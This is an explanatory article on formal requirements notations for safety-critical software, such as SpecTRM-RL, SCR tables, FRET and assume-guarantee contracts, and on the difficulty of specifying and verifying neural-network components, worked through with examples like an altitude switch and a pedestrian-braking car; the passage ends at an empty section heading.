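# Formal requirements methods for safety-critical software and their use in checking neural networks

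## What formal requirements are and why learned components strain them

A requirement states what a system must do or must never do, in terms that let someone check whether it complies. Engineers of aircraft, trains and medical devices write requirements before they write software, and for the most dangerous functions they often write them formally. A formal requirement uses a notation with a defined mathematical meaning, so that a tool can find gaps and contradictions before any code exists. These methods were developed for software written by hand, but many newer systems contain learned components. These are parts, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

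### Requirement, design and test

In lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Nancy Leveson, an engineer who works on software safety, distinguishes requirements, which describe what a system will do, from design, which describes how it will do it. "The car shall stop before it reaches a pedestrian" is a requirement. "A camera behind the windscreen feeds a neural network" is a design decision, and a design that uses radar instead could meet the same requirement. A requirement applies to every case its wording covers. A test is narrower than either a requirement or a design, because it only checks whether the system gives the expected response to one input.

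Leveson also wants requirements to be testable. The requirement that a system be "easy to use by experienced controllers" fails this standard because nobody could tell whether it had been met. Under her replacement, experienced controllers must be able to use every function after two hours of training, and must then average no more than two errors a day.

Her notes grade specifications by precision. Free prose is informal. Formatted notations, such as the diagram language UML, have a standard syntax but a loose meaning. In a formal notation both syntax and meaning are rigorous. One of her own examples shows what the last step buys. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, advises pilots to climb or descend, and it must not reverse its advice too late. The constraint forbids a reversal when four seconds or less remain to the closest point of approach, or when ten seconds or less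 remain and the aircraft are under 200 feet apart vertically. With t for the seconds remaining and h for the vertical separation in feet, this becomes:

(t ≤ 4) or (t ≤ 10 and h < 200) ⟹ no reversal

The rule now gives a definite result for every pair of values. At nine seconds, it forbids a reversal at 190 feet but not at 210. If another engineer adds a rule that requires a reversal whenever separation drops below 300 feet, a tool can find the values where the two rules conflict, such as eight seconds and 150 feet, without anyone having to imagine that encounter. However, formal specifications can be hard to read without training, as Leveson's notes acknowledge.

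### The control loop

Most safety-critical software controls something physical. The *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a hazard-analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, describes this control as a loop. A controller issues commands, and actuators turn them into physical action on the controlled process, such as an aircraft on a runway or a chemical reactor. Sensors measure the process and return feedback to the controller. The controller contains a process model, which is its stored representation of the state of the process, and a control algorithm, which uses that model to choose the next command. Faults can arise anywhere in the loop. If a sensor fails, feedback arrives late, or the process model records that a car is in park when it is in reverse, a correct algorithm can issue a dangerous command.

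A neural network can occupy two places in this loop. As a perception component, it sits between the sensor and the control algorithm and turns raw camera pixels into an entry for the process model, such as "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead". As a decision component, it replaces the control algorithm and turns a state already expressed in physical quantities into a command. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists aviation candidates for both, including cameras that spot debris on a runway and the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

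Requirements are much easier to write for a decision network than for a perception network. The inputs of a decision network are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can state a condition on them directly, much like the TCAS rule above. A perception network takes images as input, and nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian.

### From hazard to code and back

Engineers classically derive a software requirement from a hazard, which is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss. The *STPA Handbook* gives the example of an aircraft on the ground coming too close to other objects. This can happen if the aircraft does not decelerate enough after landing or a rejected takeoff. Inverting that condition gives the constraint that deceleration must begin within a stated number of seconds and reach at least a stated rate. Engineers then divide responsibility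 for meeting the constraint among components, and the brake control unit is assigned to engage the brakes automatically in both situations. From this they write a software requirement, then code, then tests of the requirement.

Traceability is the recorded set of links in both directions along this chain. In *SpecTRM*, Leveson, Reese and Heimdahl extend the links to the reasons behind design decisions, because a maintainer who does not know why a feature exists may remove it.

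NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared during its descent on 3 December 1999, is an example of what can happen when a link between requirements breaks. According to *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, a review board report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, under the system requirements, the software had to sample the touchdown sensors in the legs 100 times a second from before atmospheric entry, but not use the data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface (later changed to 40). The software requirements included the sampling instructions but omitted the restriction on using the data.

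The omission mattered because unfolding the legs jolted the sensors. In tests the false signal lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds on average, often long enough for two consecutive readings, which the software treated as touchdown. The software stored the false touchdown and never cleared it. At 40 metres it would have found the stored value and cut the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 20 metres per second. Unit tests checked the software requirements as written, so they did not cover the missing one. The lander sent no telemetry during descent, so the board had to infer the sequence, but it judged an early engine shutdown likely.

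Traceability makes it feasible for a certifier to approve software that someone else built. DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, rests on the principle that every line of code must trace to a requirement and every requirement to code (*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, 2023). Tracing requirements to code guards against omissions like the lander's, and tracing code to requirements exposes code that nobody asked for. DO-178C also requires developers to measure which parts of the code their requirement-based tests exercise, since code that no such test reaches may contain an unintended function or indicate a missing requirement.

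### Where a trained network breaks the chain

A neural network computes its output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple thresholds. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, adjusts them over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The program that runs the trained network is short and would look much the same whether the network detects pedestrians or runway debris, because everything specific to the task is in the weights.

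An auditor could therefore trace every line of that program to a requirement about multiplying matrices and learn nothing about whether the car will detect a child. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes the model as a specification learned from data, so a system can misbehave even when its code is technically correct. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map individual weights to the functions they implement. They add that standard coverage measures also lose their value, citing an experiment in which one randomly chosen input executed 100% of a network's code.

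Ordinary software also depends on tables of numbers, such as configuration files, and certifiers can handle these. DO-178C has a category for such files and requires the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from their contents. Dmitriev and colleagues think this is practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for a large network.

Neural networks also cause a problem on the requirements side, separate from the one on the code side, and for perception it is probably the worse of the two. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, observed that where an application needs a neural network, engineers typically cannot break its requirements down into low-level ones. If they could write the rules for recognising a pedestrian, they could program them. In the runway detector example from *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine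 Learning* (2021), developers use millions of images instead of a full specification, "betting that the data experience will complete the requirement capture", which leaves part of the requirement implicit in the images.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that developers can still trace a requirement to training data and test cases, but typically not to the elements of the model that fulfil it. They can show that particular examples work, but not that all cases do. Besides more testing, the paper suggests narrower requirements that specify which cases the component can and cannot detect. These provide more assurance but make the system less capable or limit its use.

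The break matters more when a failure would do more harm. DO-178C grades software from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Dmitriev and colleagues show that a network can meet every objective at level D, because the standard sets no objectives for low-level requirements at that level. A function whose failure would kill people cannot be certified at level D. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) still tells other regulators that learned behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by handing requirements down from system to component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) names traceability from the system's operating conditions down to the network as a key remaining challenge under the agency's framework.

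A classical black-box specification describes a component only by its inputs and outputs, so it can apply to a neural network as easily as to a program. Leveson and her co-authors adopted such models to keep the review of behaviour separate from the review of implementation. The evidence has to change for a network, however, because reading the code no longer helps. Engineers must instead prove or test how the network's outputs respond to its inputs.

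### The braking example

An example is a car travelling at 50 km/h along a straight urban road. A forward-facing camera supplies images, and a neural network outputs a position and a confidence value for each pedestrian it detects in them. A conventionally programmed braking controller commands the brakes when a detected pedestrian's reported position is in the car's path and within a set distance. In control-loop terms, the camera is the sensor, the network is a perception component, the brakes are the actuator, and the controlled process is the car's motion towards the pedestrian.

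Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use almost the same system and analyse it with a relation that goes back to the requirements researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson:

D, S ⊨ R

R is the requirement, here that the car does not hit a pedestrian. S is the specification of what the machine does, so it covers both the network and the controller. D is the set of assumptions about the world: how well the brakes grip, how fast people walk, and how far the camera can see. The symbol ⊨ means that whenever D and S hold, R also holds.

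Writing D down matters more than usual with a learned component, because the training data contain assumptions that nobody wrote. When Bennaceur and colleagues varied pedestrians and weather in a simulator, the car failed to brake properly in some scenarios with small children, with people crossing from left to right, and with bad weather. They took extreme fog, however, as a sign that the assumptions needed tighter limits. Engineers call the stated conditions under which a system or component should work its operational design domain (ODD). A failure inside the ODD counts against the system, while a failure outside it shows that someone used the car where its guarantees do not apply. Either failure can injure a pedestrian, so the boundary needs as much scrutiny as the network.

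### Verification, validation and the two places to check

Verification checks whether a product meets its requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements were the right ones. NASA's systems engineering handbook describes verification as showing that "the product was built right" and validation as showing that "the right product was built". For the car, verification would check that the network reports pedestrians at the distance its requirement states, and validation would check whether that distance leaves enough room to stop.

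A product can pass the first check and fail the second. In 2008, a Learjet 60 was destroyed during a rejected takeoff in South Carolina. According to Thomas (2020), a tyre explosion damaged the landing-gear sensors, and the computer's process model switched to "in flight". The computer then did not carry out the pilots' command for reverse thrust and increased thrust instead. The accident had many causes, but the control system operated exactly as its designers had intended. Formal notation alone does not prevent such failures, because a rule can be stated exactly and still be wrong.

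Verification and validation are easy to confuse when a component is learned. A high score on a test set verifies that the network agrees with the labels on those images. It does not show whether the images include enough children, dark coats and wet evenings, which is a question of validation.

Engineers also have to choose how much of the system to check at once. Open-loop verification examines only the network, which takes in images and reports what it detects. Closed-loop verification examines the network together with the vehicle and surroundings it acts on. The results can disagree in either direction. A network that misses a pedestrian in one image and finds her in the next has made an open-loop error that may do no harm. Another network might miss pedestrians in very few images, but all of them in the half second when the car needed to start braking. Closed-loop verification catches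 the second case, and it also accounts for how braking changes what the camera sees next. It is much harder, in part because, as *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) points out, learned modules come without the specifications engineers need to reason about a system one part at a time.

Before working on the network, engineers therefore write the requirements for a system like this car in a formal notation, such as SpecTRM-RL, a state-based language from Leveson's group, and check them for gaps and contradictions. They derive from these requirements what the network must do and under which conditions. They then try to prove that the network does this, first on its own and then in the control loop. They test what they cannot prove, and add a monitor that checks the requirement while the car is on the road. Someone then has to judge whether this evidence is enough to let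 the car drive.

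## Writing and checking a SpecTRM-RL specification

SpecTRM-RL grew out of RSML (Requirements State Machine Language), a formal language that Leveson's group designed during several years of specifying the collision-avoidance system TCAS II. Computer scientists, aeronautical engineers and pilots reviewed the specification. Leveson and colleagues found that reviewers had trouble with internal events, which one part of the model broadcast to the others. Readers drew different conclusions about what the system would do, which a formal notation is meant to prevent. SpecTRM-RL therefore has no broadcast events and leaves out all other internal details of a component. It keeps RSML's tables for logical conditions, which had worked well.

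A SpecTRM-RL model is part of a longer document called an intent specification, which has five levels. The top level holds the system's goals and safety constraints, some of which come from the hazard analysis. The second holds the scientific principles on which the design relies. The third holds SpecTRM-RL models of each component's behaviour, the fourth is the design, and the fifth is the code or hardware. The links to design reasons mentioned earlier connect these levels. Leveson (2000) concedes in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* that a newcomer to TCAS could not learn how it works from the formal specification alone.

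### States, modes and outputs

A SpecTRM-RL specification describes a state machine in readable notation. A state machine is a finite set of states with transitions between them. Each transition has a trigger condition on the values and times of the inputs. If the machine is in state q and the trigger condition p on an outgoing transition becomes true, the function δ(q, p) gives the next state and γ(q, p) gives the condition that the output must meet. Engineers define these functions by filling in tables. Each table translates into the machine in only one way, so a tool can analyse the tables mathematically.

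Leveson's worked example is an altitude switch, based on an unpublished specification by Steve Miller of the avionics company Rockwell Collins. The switch reads three altimeters, one analogue and two digital, and turns on an unnamed "device of interest" (DOI) when the aircraft descends through 2,000 feet.

The specification separates three kinds of information about the switch:

- **Supervisory mode** records who is giving the switch its instructions. Here that is always the cockpit, but a flight control computer may take orders from the pilot at one moment and from another computer at the next, and people make mistakes when they lose track of which.
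- **Control modes** describe the switch's own behaviour. It is starting up, operational or stopped by a detected fault, and it is also either inhibited by a cockpit button or not.
- **Inferred process state** is the process model from the control loop, and covers the aircraft's altitude, the status of the device and the validity of each altimeter's data.

The process state is "inferred" because the switch determines it only from its inputs. The device may have failed while the model still records it as on. The model stores altitude as one of four values rather than in feet, since these are all the switch needs to decide: Below-threshold, At-or-above-threshold, Cannot-be-determined and Unknown.

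A SpecTRM-RL specification starts from the outputs and works back to the inputs. A reviewer mostly wants to know what can make the system issue a given command. RSML and Statecharts, a widely used diagram notation for state machines, contain this information, but the reader has to search for it. Jaffe and Leveson (1989), in *Completeness, Robustness, and Safety in Real-Time Software Requirements Specification*, had already given a logical reason to focus on outputs. They treat each requirement as a two-way implication:

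trigger ⟺ output

The output must occur when the trigger holds, and it must not occur at any other time. The requirement "when the aircraft descends through 2,000 feet, turn on the device" covers only the first condition, so a switch that also turned the device on at random would satisfy it.

### The altitude switch, row by row

DOI-Power-On is the command that turns on the device. The switch sends it when this table is true:

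| Condition | Required value |
|---|---|
| Control mode is Operational | T |
| Control mode is Not Inhibited | T |
| DOI-Status = On | F |
| Altitude = Below-threshold | T |
| Prev(Altitude) = At-or-above-threshold | T |

This is an AND/OR table. A column is true when every condition in it has the value shown, and the table is true when at least one column is true. A dot or an empty cell means the condition does not matter in that column. DOI-Power-On has a single column, so all five rows must match.

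The Operational row blocks the command while the switch is starting up and after it has detected an internal fault. The Not Inhibited row lets the crew block the command with a button. SpecTRM-RL requires every column of an output table to refer to the control modes, and a command cannot occur in a mode that the table does not mention.

The third row stops the switch from powering a device that is already on. The required value is F, so the row also matches when the status is Unknown, and the switch then sends the command. In a comment field, Leveson records her assumption that the restriction is there to avoid needless switching, not because a second command might damage the device.

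The last two rows together describe a descent through the threshold. If successive readings are 2,040, 1,990 and 1,940 feet, the command goes out at 1,990 because the altitude is below the threshold and the previous value was not. At 1,940 the previous value is already Below-threshold, so nothing happens. The Prev row is there because, if someone turns off the switch while the aircraft is low, the device must stay off until the aircraft has climbed above 2,000 feet and come down again.

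Further tables define each value of Altitude:

- **Unknown** applies in any of three cases, each with its own column: at startup, when the pilot presses reset, or when no altimeter has sent recent data.
- **Below-threshold** applies if any altimeter with valid data is below 2,000 feet.
- **At-or-above-threshold** applies if at least one valid altimeter is at or above 2,000 feet and none is below.
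- **Cannot-be-determined** applies if all three altimeters report that they have failed or are under test.

One valid low reading therefore outweighs two high ones.

The input pages define what counts as a recent reading. A digital altimeter sends about one reading a second. When a message arrives, the input takes the message's value. If no new message arrives, the input keeps the old value for up to 2 seconds after the last message, then becomes Obsolete. The input is also Obsolete when the power first comes on.

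The page for DOI-Power-On has separate fields for timing. The switch must begin sending the signal at once and finish within 50 milliseconds. The feedback fields describe how the switch finds out whether the command worked. The device's status signal should change to on between 2 and 4 seconds later, and if it does not, DOI-Status becomes Fault-Detected. Another field is for the command that reverses this one. There, Leveson wrote that some other component turns the device off and added, "Do not know which ones." The field for what to do if the switch misses its deadline still contains only a prompt. She argues that such fields are useful even when nobody can fill them in yet, because the writer has to supply the information or mark it as irrelevant. Engineers who later build or maintain the system can then tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

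### What happens without the 2-second limit

Suppose the specification omitted the 2-second limit for one of the digital altimeters, and that altimeter stops sending messages as the aircraft climbs through 1,900 feet after take-off. The switch keeps the altimeter's last reading, 1,900 feet, and its last status, normal. One valid low reading is enough for Below-threshold, so Altitude stays at Below-threshold for the whole flight. When the aircraft descends through 2,000 feet to land, the previous value is not At-or-above-threshold, so the switch does not send the command. If the crew relies on the device near the ground, they do not have it, even though the other two altimeters worked.

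With the limit in place, the dead altimeter's data become obsolete after 2 seconds and its status becomes Unknown. The other two altimeters then determine the altitude, and the switch works as intended on the way down.

The Unknown value prevents a different error. SpecTRM-RL requires it for every variable that describes the controlled process, and makes it the default at startup and after any interruption in input processing. If Altitude started as At-or-above-threshold instead, a mechanic could restart the electronics of a parked aircraft, the first reading would change the value to Below-threshold, and the switch would respond to a descent that never happened. If the device were a powerful radio transmitter, this could injure someone. Leveson attributes many accidents to the assumption that the process stays the same while the computer is idle, or to wrong initial values after a restart.

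### The completeness criteria

Leveson's group began collecting rules for finding such omissions in the mid-1980s, after finding little written about them. The group derived 26 criteria by examining each part of a control loop and drawing on past accidents. By 2000 there were about 60. Many of the later criteria concern how people interact with the computer, particularly how operators lose track of its mode.

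Completeness has a wider meaning here than in logic. In the narrow sense, a specification is complete if it defines a response to every possible input. Leveson asks whether it contains enough detail to tell a safe design from an unsafe one. The narrow sense covers three of the criteria, which a tool can check:

1. Every state has a transition for every possible input.
2. The conditions on the transitions out of each state, joined by OR, form a tautology, meaning that at least one of them is true whatever happens.
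3. Every state has a transition for the case where no input arrives within a given time, known as a timeout.

The altimeter input passes the second check. Let m mean that a new message has just arrived, and s that the last one is more than 2 seconds old. Apart from power-up, the three cases are:

m ∨ (¬m ∧ ¬s) ∨ (¬m ∧ s)

This formula is always true. If an engineer forgets the last case, the formula is false during a long silence and a tool reports the gap. But if the engineer writes "keep the old value until a new message arrives", the formula becomes m ∨ ¬m, which is also a tautology. The software would again keep the old value after the altimeter died, and the tautology check would not catch the error. The criteria therefore require a timeout separately.

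The definition of Altitude, which Leveson presents as a partial example, fails the second check as printed. If one altimeter reports a failure and the other two stop sending data, no column is true. Below-threshold and At-or-above-threshold don't apply because no altimeter has valid data, Unknown requires all three to have stopped sending data, and Cannot-be-determined requires all three to report a failure or a test. The definition is also inconsistent, meaning that it demands incompatible responses in the same situation. If the pilot presses reset while an altimeter has a valid reading of 1,500 feet, one column makes the altitude Unknown and another makes it Below-threshold. A reader can easily miss both problems because each table makes sense on its own, but a program that goes through the combinations will find them.

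Jaffe and Leveson warn that passing the tautology test may mean little, since as few as two requirements can pass it. The test becomes more useful as engineers write down more assumptions. For example, once a requirement mentions inputs greater than 5, the specification must also define a response to inputs of 5 or less and to the absence of any input in order to pass. If the specification states no range for its inputs, the test does not reveal that these cases are missing.

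Many of the other criteria therefore tell engineers which assumptions and behaviours to write down. The software should use every sensor input, and if it never produces some legal output value, someone should find out why. Most commands need a counterpart that undoes them, so a system that warns an air traffic controller about a low aircraft should also report when the aircraft is back at a safe altitude. Losing a single input should block a command that increases a hazard, but not one that reduces a hazard. Leveson says people or fairly simple tools can check most of the criteria that the language does not enforce.

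### What only an expert can find

No such rule can show that a specification contains the right functions. Jaffe and Leveson use the example of an autopilot that may or may not be meant to control the throttle. If the requirements do not mention the throttle, no analysis of the text can show whether someone forgot it. They call having the right functions external completeness, and leave it to engineers who study the system as a whole. Their criteria address internal completeness, which covers only what follows from requirements that are already there.

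Experts are also needed where a specification defines a response to every case but one of the responses is wrong. The altitude switch specification seems to contain an example. An aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet a minute, and all three altimeters stop sending data for four seconds just after a reading of 2,010 feet. After two seconds, Altitude becomes Unknown. When the data return, the aircraft is at about 1,940 feet and Altitude becomes Below-threshold. If Prev refers to the value immediately before, that value is Unknown, not At-or-above-threshold, so the switch does not send the command and the device stays off for the rest of the descent.

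None of the three checks would detect this problem, because the tables define every step. Allowing the command to go out after Unknown as well would fix it, but the switch would then turn on the device after a restart at low altitude, which the requirements forbid. Somebody has to decide which error is worse, based on what the device is for.

Leveson and colleagues conclude from their industrial projects that expert reviewers will find the most important errors. For TCAS, finding the subtle errors took knowledge of aviation rules, aeronautical engineering and human psychology, which no analysis tool contains. People also have to judge the tools' results. This is Leveson and colleagues' main argument for a language that pilots can read, and they say readers need to know only a few features of the state machine, which take minutes to explain. *Making Formal Methods Practical*, by Zimmerman,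 Rodriguez and colleagues, reports that many in industry consider formal methods slow to learn, and that some of the methods had not yet been shown to work on systems of realistic complexity.

Leveson found a flaw in her own original specification of the altitude switch when she applied the criteria to it. She had combined all the control modes into one set, as if the switch could be either operational or inhibited. It can be both at once, so she split the modes into two sets.

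### How good the evidence is

Mats Heimdahl and Leveson described an automatic check of completeness and consistency for RSML in 1996 and tried it on the TCAS II requirements. The check works directly on the tables, without listing the enormous number of states that a system of that size could reach. Tools for SCR, another tabular notation, run similar checks. The TCAS II work is good evidence that the method can handle a real avionics specification, but weaker evidence about safety, because it does not show how many of the flaws it found would have been missed by an ordinary review.

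Leveson reports experimental validation of the wider criteria on spacecraft of NASA and NASDA, Japan's space agency at the time. She says the experiments supported the criteria's usefulness for detecting information that engineers commonly leave out, but she gives no counts. Engineers also turned the criteria into checklists for radar systems, for the Japanese module of the planned space station and for inspectors of medical devices. They told her group that the criteria were very useful for finding important flaws but hard to apply as a checklist, so the group built them into the language. This evidence, all from the people who developed the criteria, makes a reasonable case for using them but does not measure how much they help.

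Leveson is more sceptical about formal notation itself. She notes that no experiment had ever tested the common suggestion that writing requirements formally is enough to expose what is missing. She had seen many formal specifications that left out extremely important information, and some languages had no way to express it. She also cites psychological experiments in which people solved problems better with no description than with an incomplete one. In a study of fault trees, which are diagrams of how a system can fail, even experts overlooked causes that the diagram omitted. These experiments did not concern software requirements, but they suggest that a neat, formal but incomplete specification could do harm because reviewers trust it.

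### Theano: checking 160 tables

*Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements* (Menghi, Balai and colleagues, 2024) measures what automatic checking can achieve when requirements refer to the past, as the Prev row does. It covers Requirements Tables, a feature of the engineering software Simulink in which each row pairs a precondition with a postcondition. As of a 2022 release, Simulink could check these tables only if they did not constrain behaviour over time. Menghi and colleagues prove that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case. Their tool, Theano, translates a table into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which searches for values that make a formula true or tries to prove that none exist.

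They built 160 tables from four templates by inserting 40 threshold values, from 50 to 2,000. By design, half the tables were complete and half were consistent, in all four combinations. They ran each table ten times with each of eight translations, with a limit of two hours per run. Four of the translations look only at a fixed number of time steps, and these gave the better results:

| Question | Result with a fixed number of steps |
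|---|---|
| Is the table complete or incomplete? | Correct answer for all 160 tables, usually within 15 seconds |
| Does an inconsistent table contain a conflict? | Conflict found in all 80 inconsistent tables, within three minutes |
| Is a consistent table free of conflicts? | No answer for any of the 80 consistent tables within two hours |

Proving a table consistent is harder than proving it inconsistent, because the solver has to rule out every sequence of inputs for which no output satisfies every row, instead of finding just one. When Menghi and colleagues reduced the threshold to 10, Theano confirmed consistency in most runs, but one confirmation still took about 100 minutes. For most thresholds between 15 and 50, it did not confirm consistency in any run.

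If an engineer runs such a tool for two hours and it finds no conflict, the requirements may therefore still be inconsistent. Menghi and colleagues suggest running it repeatedly with more steps and more time, so that confidence grows each time it finds no conflict. However, the answer is reliable only if the number of steps is large enough. Menghi and colleagues could choose a suitable number because they knew the threshold in each table, but engineers with a real specification may not know how many steps are enough.

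The 160 tables were also artificial, since no public collection of real ones with these features existed. The journal version, Menghi (2025), has the same title and adds a practical automotive example. Theano found that two of 14 versions of one table were inconsistent and five were incomplete. This is only one example, but it shows that such errors do appear while engineers are working on a table.

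*Theano* (Zanenga, Bisceglia and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the tool on a small cruise control. The first table has one row, which increases the throttle if the car is slower than the target speed. Theano reports that the table is incomplete, because no row covers a car at or above the target. The second version adds a row that reduces the throttle when the car is too fast and a row that keeps it constant within 2 km/h of the target. Theano reports a conflict, because a car that is 1 km/h too slow must both increase the throttle and keep it constant. Theano finds no further problems in the third version, where a car at or below the target must not reduce the throttle and a car at or above the target must not increase it.

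A controller that never moves the throttle satisfies every row of the third version. If the driver sets a target of 100 km/h while travelling at 60, the car may stay at 60 indefinitely. The first version required the car to speed up, but the repair made the table complete and consistent by removing that requirement. Theano cannot detect this problem because nothing in the table states that the car should reach the target speed.

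### Use of SpecTRM-RL since 2000

In 2000 Leveson described SpecTRM-RL as an experimental tool that was still changing. Her group was using it to specify the vertical flight control system of the MD-11 airliner and the software of an autonomous helicopter. Safeware Engineering Corporation developed a commercial version, which NASA presented as a product for aerospace, cars, defence and medical devices, with consulting and training for customers.

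*Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, a later set of slides by Thomas (2011 or after), derives the tables from System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the hazard analysis method introduced earlier with the control loop. An engineer lists the combinations of conditions in which a command could occur and marks those in which giving or withholding it is hazardous. A program then produces the table. The resulting table for the command to open a train's doors has three columns: the train has stopped at a platform, it has stopped and there is an emergency, or it has stopped and the doors are closing on someone.

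The program can also detect situations in which both choices are hazardous. Thomas's example is a valve that isolates a steam generator in a nuclear power plant. If a pipe has burst and the other cooling systems are inadequate, leaving the valve open may spread contamination, but closing it cuts off the only adequate cooling. The program reports the conflict, and engineers have to decide what the valve should do. The applications Thomas lists for this formal version of the analysis include a radiation therapy machine, adaptive cruise control and a Japanese cargo spacecraft. These show that people continued to use the hazard analysis and tables in this style, but not necessarily the SpecTRM software. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the software.

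## Choosing among requirements notations

SpecTRM-RL is only one of many requirements notations with a formal meaning. Lorch, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Methods in Requirements Engineering*, counted 59 tools that analyse such requirements, though many are research prototypes that nobody develops any more. The main alternatives include SCR tables, the structured English of NASA's FRET, assume-guarantee contracts and signal temporal logic. They differ in what they can express and in what their tools can check. One requirement for the braking car brings out the differences:

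*When a pedestrian is reported within the threshold distance, braking shall start within 0.5 seconds.*

### SCR tables

Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory began developing SCR (Software Cost Reduction) in the late 1970s and used it to specify the flight program of the Navy's A-7 aircraft. Heitmeyer, in *Formal Methods for Specifying, Validating, and Verifying Requirements*, describes an SCR specification as a set of relations between monitored variables, which are quantities in the environment that the system observes, and controlled variables, which are quantities that it changes.

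A condition table fixes a variable's value for as long as some condition holds. An event table changes the value at the moment something happens. The event @T(c) occurs when condition c goes from false to true. If c is the condition's value in the current state and c′ its value in the next, then:

@T(c) = ¬c ∧ c′

Adding "WHEN d" limits the event to cases where d already holds in the current state. Heitmeyer's example is a system that starts safety injection when the water pressure in a nuclear plant's cooling system drops too low. A condition table specifies that injection is on in the low-pressure mode unless someone has overridden it. An event table specifies that the override takes effect when an operator turns on a block switch while the reset switch is off.

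For the car, an event table would contain this entry:

@T(mPedestrianDistance ≤ Threshold): cBrakes′ = On

Before writing the requirement, the engineer has to decide what mPedestrianDistance measures. If the system is the whole car, the variable is the pedestrian's actual distance, and a network that misses her can cause a violation. If the system is only the braking controller, the variable is the distance the network reports, so the controller can meet its requirement even when the car hits someone the network never detected. The word "reported" in the English sentence suggests the narrower reading, but a hurried reader could easily miss it.

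The table also needs an event that turns the brakes off, which is missing from the English sentence. The 0.5-second deadline does not fit in this entry because the entry defines only the next state. The engineer must record it separately or treat time as another monitored variable.

SCR's strength is its consistency checker, which also finds circular definitions. Like the RSML check, it works directly on the tables, so engineers can run it early and often. Engineers at Rockwell used the SCR tools to find 24 errors, many of them serious, in a flight guidance system's specification. They found a third of the errors while writing the tables, a third with the checker and a third by running the simulator. They therefore found two-thirds of the errors through work that depends on human judgement, much as Leveson would expect. A weakness of SCR is that readers struggle to see how the parts of a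 large specification relate. The toolset includes a separate browser for tracing which variables depend on which.

### FRET's structured English

FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, accepts sentences in a restricted English called FRETISH and translates them into temporal logic. Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always from now on", F "at some time from now on", and X "at the next time step". A bounded operator such as F[0,30] means "at some time within the next 30 steps".

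Each FRETISH sentence has up to six fields in its basic form. The component, the word "shall" and the response are mandatory. The scope (the modes in which the requirement applies), the condition and the timing are optional. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, explain that the combination of scope, condition and timing selects one of 160 templates, each with its own formula. The user never has to write the formula. The braking requirement becomes:

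*upon pedestrian_within_threshold BrakeController shall within 500 milliseconds satisfy braking*

The engineer now has to choose between "upon" and "whenever". "Upon" refers to the onset of the condition, and "whenever" to every moment at which it holds. With p for the condition and b for braking, and time steps of one millisecond, the formulas are:

- **upon:** G((¬p ∧ X p) ⟹ X F[0,500] b) ∧ (p ⟹ F[0,500] b)
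- **whenever:** G(p ⟹ F[0,500] b)

Suppose a pedestrian stays within the threshold for three seconds, and the car starts braking after 0.3 seconds but releases the brakes after one second. This satisfies the "upon" version because braking began in time, but violates the "whenever" version because the pedestrian is still close for more than a second while the car does not brake again.

The "upon" version also misses a second pedestrian who steps out while the network is still reporting the first. Because p is already true, the requirement isn't triggered again and creates no new duty to brake. The last part of the formula for FRET's "upon" does cover a condition that is true from the start. SCR's @T(c) doesn't cover that case, so it would need a separate rule for a car that starts up with a pedestrian already in front of it.

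People who do not read logic can review FRET's sentences, but a sentence may not mean what they assume. For example, if the engineer leaves out the timing, FRET uses "eventually", so a car that brakes a minute later satisfies the requirement.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

A contract splits a requirement into what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. SpeAR, a tool from the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the avionics company now called Collins Aerospace, writes specifications as contracts. According to *SPEAR* (2014), a poster about the tool, each specification must have an explicit interface, assumptions and requirements. SpeAR translates the specifications into the programming language Lustre. A model checker, a program that searches all reachable behaviour for a violation, then tests whether the components' requirements together imply each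 system requirement.

The 0.5 seconds could be divided like this, with invented figures:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Braking controller | Reports arrive at least every 0.1 seconds | A brake command within 0.2 seconds of a report inside the threshold |
| Brakes | Each command lasts at least 0.1 seconds | Braking starts within 0.3 seconds of a command |

The deadlines add up to 0.5 seconds, but the division has a gap because the controller does not guarantee how long its command lasts. If it sends a pulse of 0.05 seconds, the brakes' assumption fails and their guarantee no longer applies. A contract exposes such gaps between components, whereas the original sentence treats everything between the report and the brakes as one thing.

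SpeAR's developers warned in 2014 that the tool did not support precise timing and that model checking limits the size of the systems it can analyze. The model checker also could not handle an unbounded "eventually", so users had to set a deadline. The tool's code page, *SpeAR*, still lists real-time patterns as future work. A real-time contract like the one above would therefore need a simplified model of time or a different tool.

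Contracts suit learned components because they state assumptions separately from guarantees. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend listing the sensor quality, environmental conditions and operational design domain that a network depends on. The guarantees could cover its permitted outputs, its response time and how it expresses uncertainty. They stress that such a contract is documentation, and that writing down a property does not ensure the network has it.

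### Signal temporal logic

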